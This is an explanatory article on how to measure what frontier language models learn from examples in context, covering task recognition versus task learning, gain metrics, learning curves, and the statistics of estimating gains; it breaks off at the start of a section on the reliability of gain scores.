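# Measuring how much frontier language models learn from a new task in context

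## What a gain from examples is, and why prior training blurs it

A large language model can get better at a task when its prompt contains worked examples, even though its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, don't change. Researchers use the term in-context learning for an improvement on a task that comes from the model's context, which is the text available to it when it produces an answer. They usually measure it by running the same test with and without examples and comparing the scores.

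Suppose a tester invents an arithmetic operation, names it "gluv" and writes several hundred test questions. A model answers 40% correctly when given only a one-line instruction, and 70% when also given sixteen solved gluv problems. The 30-point gain from the examples could mean that the model learned a rule it had never met, or that gluv is an old operation under a new name and the examples only showed which one the tester had in mind.

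The score with no examples is the zero-shot score, S(0). The score with k examples is the k-shot score, S(k). The gain is the difference between them:

G(k) = S(k) − S(0)

For gluv, G(16) = 70 − 40 = 30 points. A plot of S(k) against k is a learning curve. The marginal gain is the improvement from one more example, S(k+1) − S(k).

Subtracting S(0) removes only the prior knowledge that the model could use without examples. Anything the model already knew but could not apply until the examples showed what was relevant is still counted in the gain. The general name for this problem is pretraining exposure, which covers everything relevant to the test task that the model met in training, including later stages such as reinforcement learning. Exposure can also make a gain too small. If the training data had included a full definition of gluv, the model might have scored 95% with no examples, and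 it could then have gained at most five points, however well it learned from them.

### Recognising a task or learning it

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two explanations names and definitions. In task recognition, the model identifies from the examples which task it faces, and then does that task with what training already gave it. In task learning, the model acquires from the examples a mapping from inputs to answers that it did not have. The difference lies in whether it matters which answer goes with which input. Call the examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ), and let x be a new question and y its answer. Under pure task recognition,

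p(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)) = p(y | x, {x₁, …, xₖ}, {y₁, …, yₖ})

In task recognition, the model's prediction is the same whether the prompt gives each input with its answer or lists the inputs and answers separately, whereas task learning needs the pairing.

Either process could have produced the gluv result. Suppose gluv is the greatest common divisor, but the instruction doesn't make clear whether the tester wants that or the least common multiple. On long numbers, the model computes greatest common divisors correctly 70% of the time. Without examples, it chooses the right operation in four out of seven attempts, so it scores 4/7 × 70% = 40%. The answers in the sixteen examples are all smaller than the inputs, which rules out the least common multiple, so the model now chooses the right operation every time and scores 70%. The score would rise about as much if the tester shuffled the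 answers among the sixteen problems, because small answers would still suggest the greatest common divisor.

Now suppose instead that gluv adds the two numbers plus an extra amount that depends on the last digit of the first number. The tester drew the ten extra amounts at random, and four of them were zero. The instruction calls gluv "a kind of addition", so without examples the model simply adds, which is right for four of the ten digits, or 40%. The examples cover three of the six digits with a nonzero extra amount. The model applies those three amounts and is now right for seven digits, or 70%. No training text contained the extra amounts, so the model must have learned them from the examples, and shuffling the examples' answers would remove the gain.

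The scores are identical in both versions, so S(0) and S(16) alone are not enough to tell them apart. The tester needs another run or independent knowledge of what the model was already trained on.

Most real tasks mix recognition and learning, and the boundary between them is less firm than the definitions imply. Even the surcharge version requires addition and table look-up, which the model already knew. Pan and colleagues concede that a model handling a new mapping may be matching it to concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of task recognition. However, there is some evidence that the distinction corresponds to something inside the models. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) identified separate groups of attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text)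 for recognition and for learning, and tested their roles by disabling them and steering the model's internal states.

Memorised test material can also produce a gain. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found in *Memorization in In-Context Learning* that examples in a prompt usually bring out more memorised training data than a zero-shot prompt does, and that the examples' inputs, without their labels, have the most effect. Where examples beat the zero-shot score, performance correlated very strongly with how much memorised data surfaced. Testers therefore need to consider memorisation when they use a published benchmark, but not when they use newly written questions like the gluv ones.

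### Learning this task and learning the next one

A model's ability to use examples comes from training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, described two nested loops. The outer loop is training, in which the weights change over an enormous range of text and the model acquires a broad set of skills, including picking up a pattern that recurs within one document. The inner loop, called in-context learning, runs when somebody uses the model. The weights stay fixed while the model adapts to the task in its context. Meta-learning means learning, across many tasks, how to learn a new one, and for language models it happens mainly in the outer loop.

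The same training run supplied both what a model already knew about gluv and its general skill at learning from examples. A tester who wants to know how well the model learns gluv would like to exclude that knowledge but keep the skill.

G(k) expresses how much examples improve performance on the task at hand. Whether seeing that task also improves the learning of later ones is a separate question. Suppose the tester invents another operation, "plim", and a model that hasn't seen the gluv problems gains 20 points on it from sixteen examples. With the gluv problems earlier in its context, the same model gains 28. If nothing else differed between the runs, the extra eight points are a transfer gain, meaning additional gain on a new task due to having seen an earlier one.

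A good result on one question does not imply a good result on the other. A model could gain 30 points on every operation the tester invents without ever learning new operations any faster. But in an experiment by Coda-Forno and colleagues, cited in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024), language models worked through a series of related tasks within one context and learned the later tasks faster than the earlier ones. Both questions bear on general intelligence, at least under the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of it as efficiency at acquiring new skills.

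### GPT-3's learning curves

The practice of reporting zero-shot and few-shot scores side by side comes largely from the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), which typically held 10 to 100 examples. Brown and colleagues wanted tasks that were unlikely to be in the training data, so they made up five in which the model had to restore a distorted word. The few-shot column below shows scores with 100 examples.

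| Task | Zero-shot (%) | One-shot (%) | Few-shot (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove symbols inserted between letters | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 | 58.9 |
| Undo a rotation of the letters | 3.66 | 21.7 | 37.9 | 34.2 |
| Anagram, first two and last two letters fixed | 8.91 | 25.9 | 39.7 | 30.8 |
| Anagram, only first and last letters fixed | 2.28 | 8.62 | 15.1 | 12.8 |
| Reverse a word spelled backwards | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

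On symbol removal, the first example raised the score by 37 points, and the next 99 together added 22, or about a fifth of a point each. We would expect this pattern if the model identified the task largely from the first example. It does not rule out learning, since a simple rule may need only one example. On reversed words, a hundred examples did not raise the score.

Brown and colleagues took the results as a sign that GPT-3 learned these tasks at test time, because it could hardly do them zero-shot and their artificial form made them unlikely to appear in the training data. They could not confirm this with certainty. They searched the training data for overlaps with the test items, but for symbol removal the search was of little use because it ignored the symbols the model had to remove. A search for copied items would also miss exposure to the skill itself, which could have come from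 spam that puts punctuation between letters to get past word filters, a common enough kind of text on the web.

GPT-3's trivia results show a gain that is hard to attribute to task learning. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up, its score rose from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with many. The examples do not contain the answer to the next question, so the facts must have come from training. The examples presumably added the seven points by making clearer what sort of answer was expected.

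The same paper tests GPT-3 on made-up words. The researchers defined a word for it, such as "Gigamuru", a type of Japanese musical instrument, and asked for a sentence using it. GPT-3 wrote about a Gigamuru that an uncle had given as a gift and that the speaker loved to play at home. For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it used the past tense "screeghed". The meanings can only have come from the context, but GPT-3 learned how people talk about instruments and gifts in training. The demonstration was qualitative, with a handful of words and no zero-shot comparison, so it gives no value for G(k).

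Brown and colleagues left open what few-shot learning was and described a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the test examples come from the same distribution as material in the training set; further along, the task is familiar but the format is new; at the far end, the model learns a skill from scratch. They expected tasks to fall at different points, with word scrambling and nonsense words towards the far end and translation clearly dependent on training. Later work has not placed all tasks at one end. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, concluded that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training corpus but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

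### A broader definition

Worked examples are only one kind of useful context. Lampinen and colleagues propose that in-context learning covers any case in which earlier context non-trivially lowers the loss on later predictions, loss being a number that is higher the worse the predictions are. More exactly, they consider a sequence of observations o₁, …, oₜ and compare the best possible predictor that has seen all of them with the best possible predictor that sees only the current observation and its position t. Context matters if

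expected loss given (o₁, …, oₜ) < expected loss given (oₜ, t)

The definition includes position to exclude trivial cases, such as a model that always recites the same sequence. It still covers a very wide range of behavior, including working out what a pronoun refers to, following an instruction, continuing a time series, and doing better on mathematics problems after seeing other problems without their solutions.

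Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that such a broad definition may seem to make the term meaningless. They reply that a model that reads a truly novel definition and then uses it to answer questions is learning in a meaningful sense, and that simpler cases differ from this one in degree. Other work, including *Nested Learning* (2025), also uses a general definition. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) accepts that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning but finds that its ability to generalize to unseen tasks is limited.

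Under the broad definition, using an instruction is also in-context learning. A zero-shot prompt still contains an instruction, so S(0), the score without examples, can already include some learning. A well-written instruction can lower G(k) by supplying information that the model would otherwise get from the examples. The definition also leaves open where an improvement came from. Lampinen and colleagues treat that question separately, and distinguish learning a new task from recovering one that the model encountered in training.

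### Why frontier models are the hard case

That last distinction is clear in an experiment small enough for researchers to have a full list of the training tasks. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, review studies in which researchers train a model on a fixed list of linear regression tasks, each with its own coefficients. Researchers call it retrieval-based in-context learning when the model handles new data from a task on the list, and "true" in-context learning when it handles a task with coefficients that were never on the list.

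For frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, outsiders have nothing like it. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) calls early compliance "broad and vague" at best. A fair example is Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5, which puts the text data at more than 10 trillion tokens and lists web crawls, public datasets from platforms such as GitHub and HuggingFace, licensed and private data, some users' chats, synthetic text, and prompts used in reinforcement learning. Nobody could tell from these categories whether the model had practised something like gluv. Some of the data dates from July 2026, the month the model was released, so a test that was new that spring may well be included.

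Access to a model's weights would help, since experiments like those of Yang and colleagues require it. But according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on a leading capability index in September 2026 were all closed. Outside testers can do little more with such models than send prompts and read the replies. Developers often withhold even basic facts. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Google, OpenAI and four other companies no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Open models provide the weights, but none of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for its training data.

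Frontier models can also improve without the tester's examples, for example by reasoning. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that a model can reach decent accuracy with no examples when given a phrase like "Let's think step by step", and current models reason at length without it. If reasoning alone raised the zero-shot score on gluv from 40% to 60%, and the score with examples stayed at 70%, the gain would fall from 30 points to 10 even though the examples hadn't changed. Reasoning can also increase the gain if the examples lead the model to reason for longer, in which case part of the gain comes from the extra computation.

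Memory tools are another. Because the weights do not change, a model loses what it worked out in one session unless something puts it back into the prompt in the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this limitation to long-term memory loss. In AI agents, the harness, which is the software that supplies the model with context, memory and tools, restores this information. It may save the model's notes and load them again the next day, or replace a long history with a summary. The resulting improvement is still in-context learning, since it comes from text in the context, but the model and the harness produce it together. To attribute the 30 points to the examples, a tester has to keep the harness, the stored notes and the reasoning allowance the same in both runs.

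## Choosing the number that expresses the gain

With everything else held equal, the two runs give the tester two scores, S(0) and S(k), or a longer series if the tester tries several values of k. The tester can turn these scores into one number in several ways, and different ways can rank the same two models differently.

Suppose that sixteen examples raise model A from 40% to 70% on some task, and raise model B from 80% to 92%. The raw gain is G(k), the plain difference. The normalised gain divides that difference by the room for improvement. With scores written as fractions, so that 1 is a perfect score,

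normalised gain = (S(k) − S(0)) / (1 − S(0))

The change in log-odds starts from the odds of a right answer, which are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones:

change in log-odds = ln[S(k) / (1 − S(k))] − ln[S(0) / (1 − S(0))]

| Measure | Model A (40% to 70%) | Model B (80% to 92%) | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | 30 points | 12 points | A |
| Normalised gain | 30/60 = 50% | 12/20 = 60% | B |
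| Change in log-odds | 1.25 | 1.06 | A |

Suppose that, on a test of a hundred questions, model A gets 30 more right when given examples in the prompt, and model B gets 12 more. Ranking the models by raw gain counts every extra right answer equally, which suits someone who wants to know how much the examples help in practice.

Normalised gain instead compares the share of errors that the examples removed, which is 30 of 60 for A and 12 of 20 for B. This makes most sense when a task consists of separate pieces that a model either knows or doesn't know. In the version of gluv with ten extra amounts, the model could handle four digits without examples and learned three of the other six, so its normalised gain of 50% equals the share of missing digits that it learned.

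Using log-odds assumes that equal amounts of learning multiply the odds by equal factors. A's odds rose from 2:3 to 7:3, a factor of 3.5, and B's rose from 4:1 to 11.5:1, a factor of about 2.9. On this scale, going from 50% to 73% takes about as much learning as going from 88% to 95%.

### When the ranking depends on the scale

Psychologists have faced the same problem. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, discussed memory experiments in which recall drops by more percentage points in one condition than in another. Researchers want to know about the quality of the stored information, but they usually can't say how quality translates into the probability of a right answer, so the larger drop may not mean faster forgetting. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the two and applied them to one set of results. Forgetting was faster in the condition with the larger drop under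 two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions under another, and slower under the last.

If all we know is that more skill means a higher score, we can compare two gains only when one range of scores contains the other. A model that rose from 40% to 95% would have improved more than B on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order, because it would have covered all of B's range and more. A actually rose from 40% to 70%, which does not overlap with B's range, so which gain is larger depends on the scale we choose.

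Assuming that points get harder to earn near the top helps only a little. If B had gained as many points as A, that assumption would be enough to show that B learned more. But B gained fewer points in a harder region, so we would need to know how much harder that region is. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, were still working through such cases 33 years after Loftus, with examples from research on forgetting and ageing.

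### Floors and ceilings

The limits on scores may also not be 0% and 100%. If the test has four answer options, a model scores 25% on average by guessing. The usual correction for guessing replaces each score S with (S − 0.25) / 0.75. This turns A's rise into 20% to 60% and B's into 73% to 89%. The normalised gains stay at 50% and 60% because the correction cancels out. The changes in log-odds become 1.79 and 1.11, so A's lead on that measure grows.

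Errors in the answer key have the opposite effect. Suppose 5% of the key is wrong, so a perfect model would score 95%. B's normalised gain against that ceiling is 12/15, or 80%, and A's is 30/55, or about 55%. B now leads on log-odds too, by 1.75 to 1.35. A few bad questions can reverse the ranking, and testers often don't know how many their test contains.

Log-odds are unreliable near either end of the scale, even on a perfect test. They are infinite at 100%, so statisticians commonly add half a question to both the right and the wrong counts. With that correction, a model that goes from 99 to 100 right answers out of 100 gains 1.11, more than B gained from its twelve extra questions. Near 0%, GPT-3's rise from 0.09% to 0.44% on reversed words is a gain of 1.59, larger than A's, though few people would call it the better result.

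Marking can also create an artificial floor. If a model works out the right answer but writes it as a sentence where the marking program expects a number, S(0) is too low, and every measure of gain based on it includes the effect of learning the format from the examples. The tester should state the format in the zero-shot prompt and mark answers by their content.

### The record of normalised gain in education

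Normalised gain comes from physics teaching, where researchers have used it since 1998, long enough to find its faults. Hake invented it to compare courses whose students started with different amounts of knowledge. In an example from *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, a class that goes from 44% to 63% gains 19 of a possible 56 points, a normalised gain of 0.34. Hake reported that normalised gain, unlike raw gain, did not correlate with starting score.

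Later studies disagreed. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, analysed test scores from 4,551 students in 89 courses and found that normalised gain favoured groups with high starting scores. They also cite earlier work that found a bias towards groups with low ones. Noise is one possible cause, because an unlucky first test lowers the starting score and inflates the gain, so the two can appear related even when everyone learns at the same rate. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial Achievement Spectrum* (2026) lists this effect among the measure's weaknesses.

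Nissen and colleagues examined an alternative, Cohen's d, which divides the raw gain by the spread of scores among the students. That works for a class, but a single model doesn't provide a group of scores to compare, and the spread across test questions or tasks is a different quantity.

Averaging normalised gains across tasks causes further problems because normalised gain can't exceed 100% but has no lower limit. Suppose a model rises from 40% to 70% on one task and slips from 95% to 90% on another. Its normalised gains are 50% and −100%, which average to −25%. If the tester averages the scores first, the model goes from 67.5% to 80%, a normalised gain of 38%. A published average is therefore hard to interpret unless the method of averaging is also reported.

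### Using the whole learning curve

All the measures so far use two points on the learning curve and ignore how the model got from one to the other. Suppose two models both start at 40% and reach 70% with sixteen examples. One gains the same amount from every example, about 1.9 points. The other gains 15 points from each of the first two examples and nothing from the rest. The marginal gains, S(k+1) − S(k), show this difference, though they add up to 30 points for both models.

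The area under the learning curve expresses speed as one number. If K is the largest number of examples, the average height of the curve above its starting point is

average gain = [G(1) + G(2) + … + G(K)] / K

The area is about 16 points for the steady learner and 29 for the quick one. A larger K favors quick learners because the flat part of their curve counts for more. The spacing of the measurements also affects the area. Testers often save money by measuring only at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples, and a plain average of those five points gives extra weight to the early part of the curve.

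### Measures that use the model's probabilities

A score counts only whether the answer was right. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.4 while a wrong answer stays at 0.45, its top choice is still wrong and its accuracy may not move. Log-loss registers the improvement. For one question, it is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, measured in bits, and the fall in log-loss is

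L(0) − L(k)

where L(k) is the average log-loss with k examples in the prompt. In this case the probability doubled, so the fall is one bit.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, proved that the expected saving always splits into the same parts:

bits saved = information stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss

The information term is the information relevant to the answer that the model keeps from its context. Prior repair is an improvement in the model's general expectations about answers, and needs no information about the particular question. The decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one it could make from what it has stored.

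In a yes-or-no task where both answers are equally common, a model without examples might give "yes" and "no" a probability of 12.5% each and spread the rest over other phrasings. After several examples with random labels, it might give each word 50%. That would save two bits per question, even though the model still couldn't tell which answer is right. All of the saving would be prior repair, and Chlon and Huang use the same reasoning to explain why examples with random labels can help at all. A fall in log-loss therefore measures task learning and task recognition together, more finely than a rise in accuracy does but without separating them any better.

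Log-loss also leads to a measure of the whole curve. Show the model the inputs one at a time, record the log-loss on each answer before revealing it, and add up the results:

code length = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, (x₁, y₁), …, (xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁))

The name comes from data compression, where this sum is the number of bits needed to transmit the answers to somebody who has the inputs and the same model. The technical term is prequential code length, from "predictive" and "sequential". *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is the area under the loss curve, and that training a model to predict the next token minimises the same quantity. Computing it takes only one pass through the examples. Chlon and Huang prove that, on average, each step adds as many bits as a fresh test question would at that point, and confirm this on GPT-2 to within two standard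 errors.

A short code length can reflect quick learning or prior knowledge. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, deal with this by subtracting what the answers would have cost at the model's final level of skill:

excess = code length − n × (final loss per answer)

The table applies both measures to sixteen yes-or-no answers.

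| Model | Cost of each answer | Code length | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learns | 1 bit throughout | 16 bits | 0 |
| Learns after four examples | 1 bit four times, then 0.1 | 5.2 bits | 3.6 bits |
| Knew the task already | 0.1 bit throughout | 1.6 bits | 0 |

Only the model that changed has a positive excess. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure for fine-tuning, where each example updates the weights, but the sum is just as easy to compute when the examples accumulate in the context. The sum does not show what kind of change took place, since a model that needed four examples to recognise a familiar task would also get 3.6 bits. In their toy models, learning the answer format appears as a brief drop in loss at the start, which suggests where to look for this common distortion.

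The order of the examples affects the code length, so testers should use the same order for every model or average over several. The choice of examples can also matter a lot. Chlon and Huang tested a network that predicts the shape of solid objects from scattered points. One patch of points that covered the relevant feature cut the loss there from 4.99 bits to 0.05. Eight patches that missed it raised the loss to 9.06, so the loss increased along the learning curve until the useful patch was added.

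### Loss late in a text against loss early in it

An early and influential measure needs no test questions. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, took ordinary text and compared how well a model predicted the 500th token with how well it predicted the 50th. Averaged over many texts, their score is

loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

A more negative number means more improvement. In models with at least two layers, the improvement jumped early in training from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An improvement of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability.

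Text gets easier to predict for many reasons, though. By token 500, a model has seen the characters' names, the subject, the author's habits and whole phrases that will recur. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, Olsson and colleagues found that the jump in training made the model better at completing the name "Dursleys", which had already appeared, and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because earlier "Mrs" had always come before "Dursley". Copying names is in-context learning in the broad sense that Lampinen and colleagues defend, but it is very different from learning a rule for gluv. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not isolate specific behaviors, but they chose it because it does not depend on a particular choice of tasks.

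Some improvement of this kind is inevitable. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that if the statistics of the training text don't depend on position, a well-trained model's average loss cannot rise as the model reads further, and will fall if the text has any long-range structure. They also show that how fast the loss falls on one kind of text depends on the rest of the training mix.

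The score also stayed near 0.4 nats for models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the large models predicted better at every position. Most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens, so subtracting the loss at token 50 removes it. Olsson and colleagues point out that improving after that point is probably harder for a large model, because its loss is already lower. This is the same problem as with models A and B, but with loss instead of accuracy.

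In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether the token-based score tracks learning from examples. They disabled two groups of attention heads in twelve models with up to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, while function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task. Disabling function-vector heads sharply reduced accuracy with ten examples in the prompt. Disabling induction heads that were not also function-vector heads did little more harm than disabling random heads. In all but the smallest models, however, disabling induction heads hurt the token-based score more than disabling function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that few-shot accuracy and the token-based score capture "very different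 things", and they propose calling the latter "token-loss difference". Readers of a paper that reports an "in-context learning score" should check which measure it uses.

### Counting the examples saved

All these measures fix the number of examples and ask how much performance changed. A tester can also fix the performance and ask how many examples it took:

n(s) = the smallest k for which S(k) ≥ s

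A model's sample complexity at score s is the number of examples it needs to reach that score. If one model reaches 60% on gluv after four examples and another after twelve, the first needed eight fewer. The comparison does not depend on how we scale the scores, because 60% is the same level of performance for both.

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, used this idea to price a prompt in training examples. They fine-tuned the same model, RoBERTa-large, in two ways. In one, the model chose among answer classes through a newly added output layer. In the other, it filled in a blank in a written prompt that described the task. They trained on steadily larger sets of data, starting from ten examples, and drew a learning curve for each method. Then they took the band of scores that both curves passed through, from s₁ to s₂, and averaged the horizontal distance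 between them:

average advantage = (area between the curves from s₁ to s₂) / (s₂ − s₁)

The area is measured in examples times points of accuracy, so dividing it by the height of the band gives a number of examples. On MNLI, a large set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt was worth about 3,500 training examples. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it was worth about 750. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the prompt did harm, with a value of −424 examples. Some estimates are very uncertain, such as 288 ± 242 for the commonsense test COPA.

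These experiments changed the model's weights, but the same calculation works for examples in a prompt. A tester could plot one curve with the one-line gluv instruction and one without it, to see how many solved problems the instruction replaces.

Averaging the saving over a band of scores brings back some dependence on the score's scale. When Le Scao and Rush gave more weight to gains near the top of the curve, the prompt's advantage grew on MNLI and shrank on BoolQ. A tester can avoid this by reporting the saving at a few stated scores. The curves also have to share some scores. Model A's curve stops at 70% and model B's starts at 80%, so they can't be compared at any score. And since accuracy sometimes falls as a prompt gets longer, a curve can cross the same score more than once. Le Scao and Rush prevented this by plotting the best result so far at each data size, but that hides any drop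 in accuracy.

### Fitting a curve

A fitted curve uses every measured point at once and can separate a model's starting advantage from its speed. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared four formulas for the probability that a model gives to the right answer after n examples. Three are general-purpose shapes, with constants C, D, α and m that the fit determines:

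- power law: C n^(−α) + D
- bounded power law: C (1 + n/m)^(−α) + D
- logistic: C / (1 + (n/m)^(−α)) + D

They derived the fourth from Bayes' theorem. It describes a learner that already has a list of possible tasks and uses the examples to work out which one it faces. With one right task and one wrong one, the formula is

p(n) = [ρ a^(en+1) + (1 − ρ) b^(en+1)] / [ρ a^(en) + (1 − ρ) b^(en)]

Here ρ is the probability the learner assigns to the right task before seeing any examples. Each correct answer has probability a under the right task and b under the wrong one. The learner's efficiency, e, is how much evidence it extracts from one example.

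With ρ = 0.1, a = 0.9, b = 0.3 and e = 1, the learner starts out fairly sure of the wrong task and answers correctly with probability 0.36. That probability rises to 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.84 with one to four examples, and eventually levels off at 0.90. If e were 2, one example would have the effect of two. If ρ were 0.5, the curve would start at 0.60. So ρ sets the learner's head start and e sets how quickly it improves, but G(k) mixes the two. This learner never acquires a new task, yet its learning curve is smooth and convincing, so the shape of a curve is not evidence of task learning.

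Arora and colleagues first fitted the formulas to curves from small models they had trained on artificial sequences. All four fit the complete curves about equally well. When the researchers fitted only the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula was the most accurate, with an error of about 5% of the average value, against 6% for the power law, 8% for the logistic and 11% for the bounded power law. On seven real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average errors were all between 16% and 17%, and most differences were not statistically significant. The researchers therefore do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners. For the same reason, a tester shouldn't read much into fitted values of ρ and e for a real model, since formulas without those terms fit just as well.

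A more modest option is to report the slope of the fit. If C = 1 and D = 0, the logistic formula is a straight line with slope α when we plot log-odds against the logarithm of n. Suppose a model scores 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70% with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples. Its log-odds rise by about 0.21 with each doubling, and if the line continues, it will score about 74% with 32. Another model that scores 69% with one example and 70% with two or more has the same endpoint but has stopped improving.

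The slope is more informative than the endpoint when the curve is still rising at the largest k, or when two studies used different numbers of examples. The slope is also useful when the first example or two mostly teach the format, because the tester can fit the curve from the third example onwards. The endpoint is the better choice when the curve jumps or dips, or when there are only three or four points. Long prompts need care because performance can fall near the end of the context window. Arora and colleagues found this in many models and discarded the last tenth of the window before fitting.

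### When the model returns only text

Log-loss, code length and token-loss difference all require the model's probabilities. A hosted model that reports them is enough, but many tests of closed models have to work from text alone. Estimating the probabilities by repeated sampling is a poor substitute, because if a model never gives the right answer in twenty attempts, the probability of that answer could be 5% or one in a million, a difference of about sixteen bits. Reasoning adds a further complication because the probability of the final answer depends on the preceding reasoning, which varies between attempts.

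The best way to avoid a dispute over scales is to choose tasks on which the models start with equal accuracy and, after the examples, score well away from the floor and the ceiling. If two models have the same accuracy without examples, S(0), the one with the higher accuracy after k examples, S(k), shows the larger gain whether it is measured as raw gain, normalised gain or change in log-odds. Raw gain is the easiest of the three to understand. Equal starting scores are easier to get with newly invented tasks, because every model should start near chance.

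If the models' starting scores differ but their learning curves pass through the same scores, the fairest comparison is the number of examples each model needs to reach a stated score. If the curves have no scores in common, the tester should report S(0) and S(k) for each model, along with the raw gain and the change in log-odds. A ranking that holds on both measures of gain is more credible, subject to the error bars. A ranking that reverses depends on the choice of measure, so it should not be reported as a finding about the models. Normalised gain is worth adding when the task consists of separate pieces to learn.

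Reasoning effort has to be the same at every point on the curve. A fixed setting does not guarantee a fixed amount of reasoning, so the tester should also record how many tokens the model used and repeat part of the test at another setting to see whether the gain changes. Settings with the same name at two companies may allow very different amounts of computation, so comparisons between companies are less reliable than comparisons between two runs of one model. For models A and B, the tester would publish all four scores and then test both again on a harder task, where B starts below 80%.

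## How many tasks and runs a gain estimate needs

The scores of models A and B are estimates from a limited set of questions, and another set would have given somewhat different numbers. A gain is less certain than either score used to calculate it, because subtracting one from the other combines their errors.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For a score S on n independent questions, each right or wrong, it is

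SE(S) = √[S(1 − S) / n]

On 200 questions, that comes to 3.5 points for a score of 40% and 3.2 points for a score of 70%. If the runs with and without examples use separate sets of 200 questions, the squared errors add up:

SE(G) = √[(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 200] ≈ 4.7 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so a measured gain of 30 points is compatible with a true gain from 21 to 39 points.

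Comparing the gains of two models involves four scores. If each gain has a standard error of 4.7 points, the standard error of their difference is √2 × 4.7, or 6.7 points. One model would have to gain 13 points more than the other for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

### Using the same questions in both runs

The error shrinks if the tester asks the same 200 questions with and without examples. A hard question then lowers both scores, and its effect largely cancels in the subtraction. Let b be the number of questions that the model gets right only with the examples, and c the number that it gets right only without them. The gain is (b − c)/n, and

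SE(G) = √[((b + c)/n − G²) / n]

If b is 70 and c is 10, the gain is still 30 points, but its standard error falls from 4.7 to 3.9 points. If the examples never turn a right answer into a wrong one, so that b is 60 and c is 0, the standard error falls to 3.2 points.

McNemar's test uses the same two counts to check whether a gain could be due to chance. If the examples made no difference, each changed result would be equally likely to be an improvement or a loss. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here it is 60²/80 = 45. A net gain of ten questions is significant if it comes from 12 improvements and 2 losses, which gives 7.1, but not if it comes from 25 improvements and 15 losses, which gives 2.5. When few results change, the exact version of the test, which treats each change as a coin toss, is safer.

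McNemar's test applies to one model's gain. To compare the gains of two models, A and B, the tester can subtract the change in B's result on each question from the change in A's, then compute the standard error of the average difference.

Models also give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models scoring around 50% typically have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4. The same calculation applies to comparing one model's scores with two different prompts.

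Taking more answers per question reduces the variance of a score only up to a limit. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates that if question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds, because the data noise remains. The tester should average the answers to each question first, because treating five answers to each of 200 questions as 1,000 independent results would understate the error. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to reduce noise, since that can change the score being measured.

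### The reliability of a gain

Psychologists have a separate concern about gains, which matters when a tester ranks many models. They define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the test-takers. If the scores with and without examples vary equally across models, then

reliability of the gain = (mean reliability of the two scores − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

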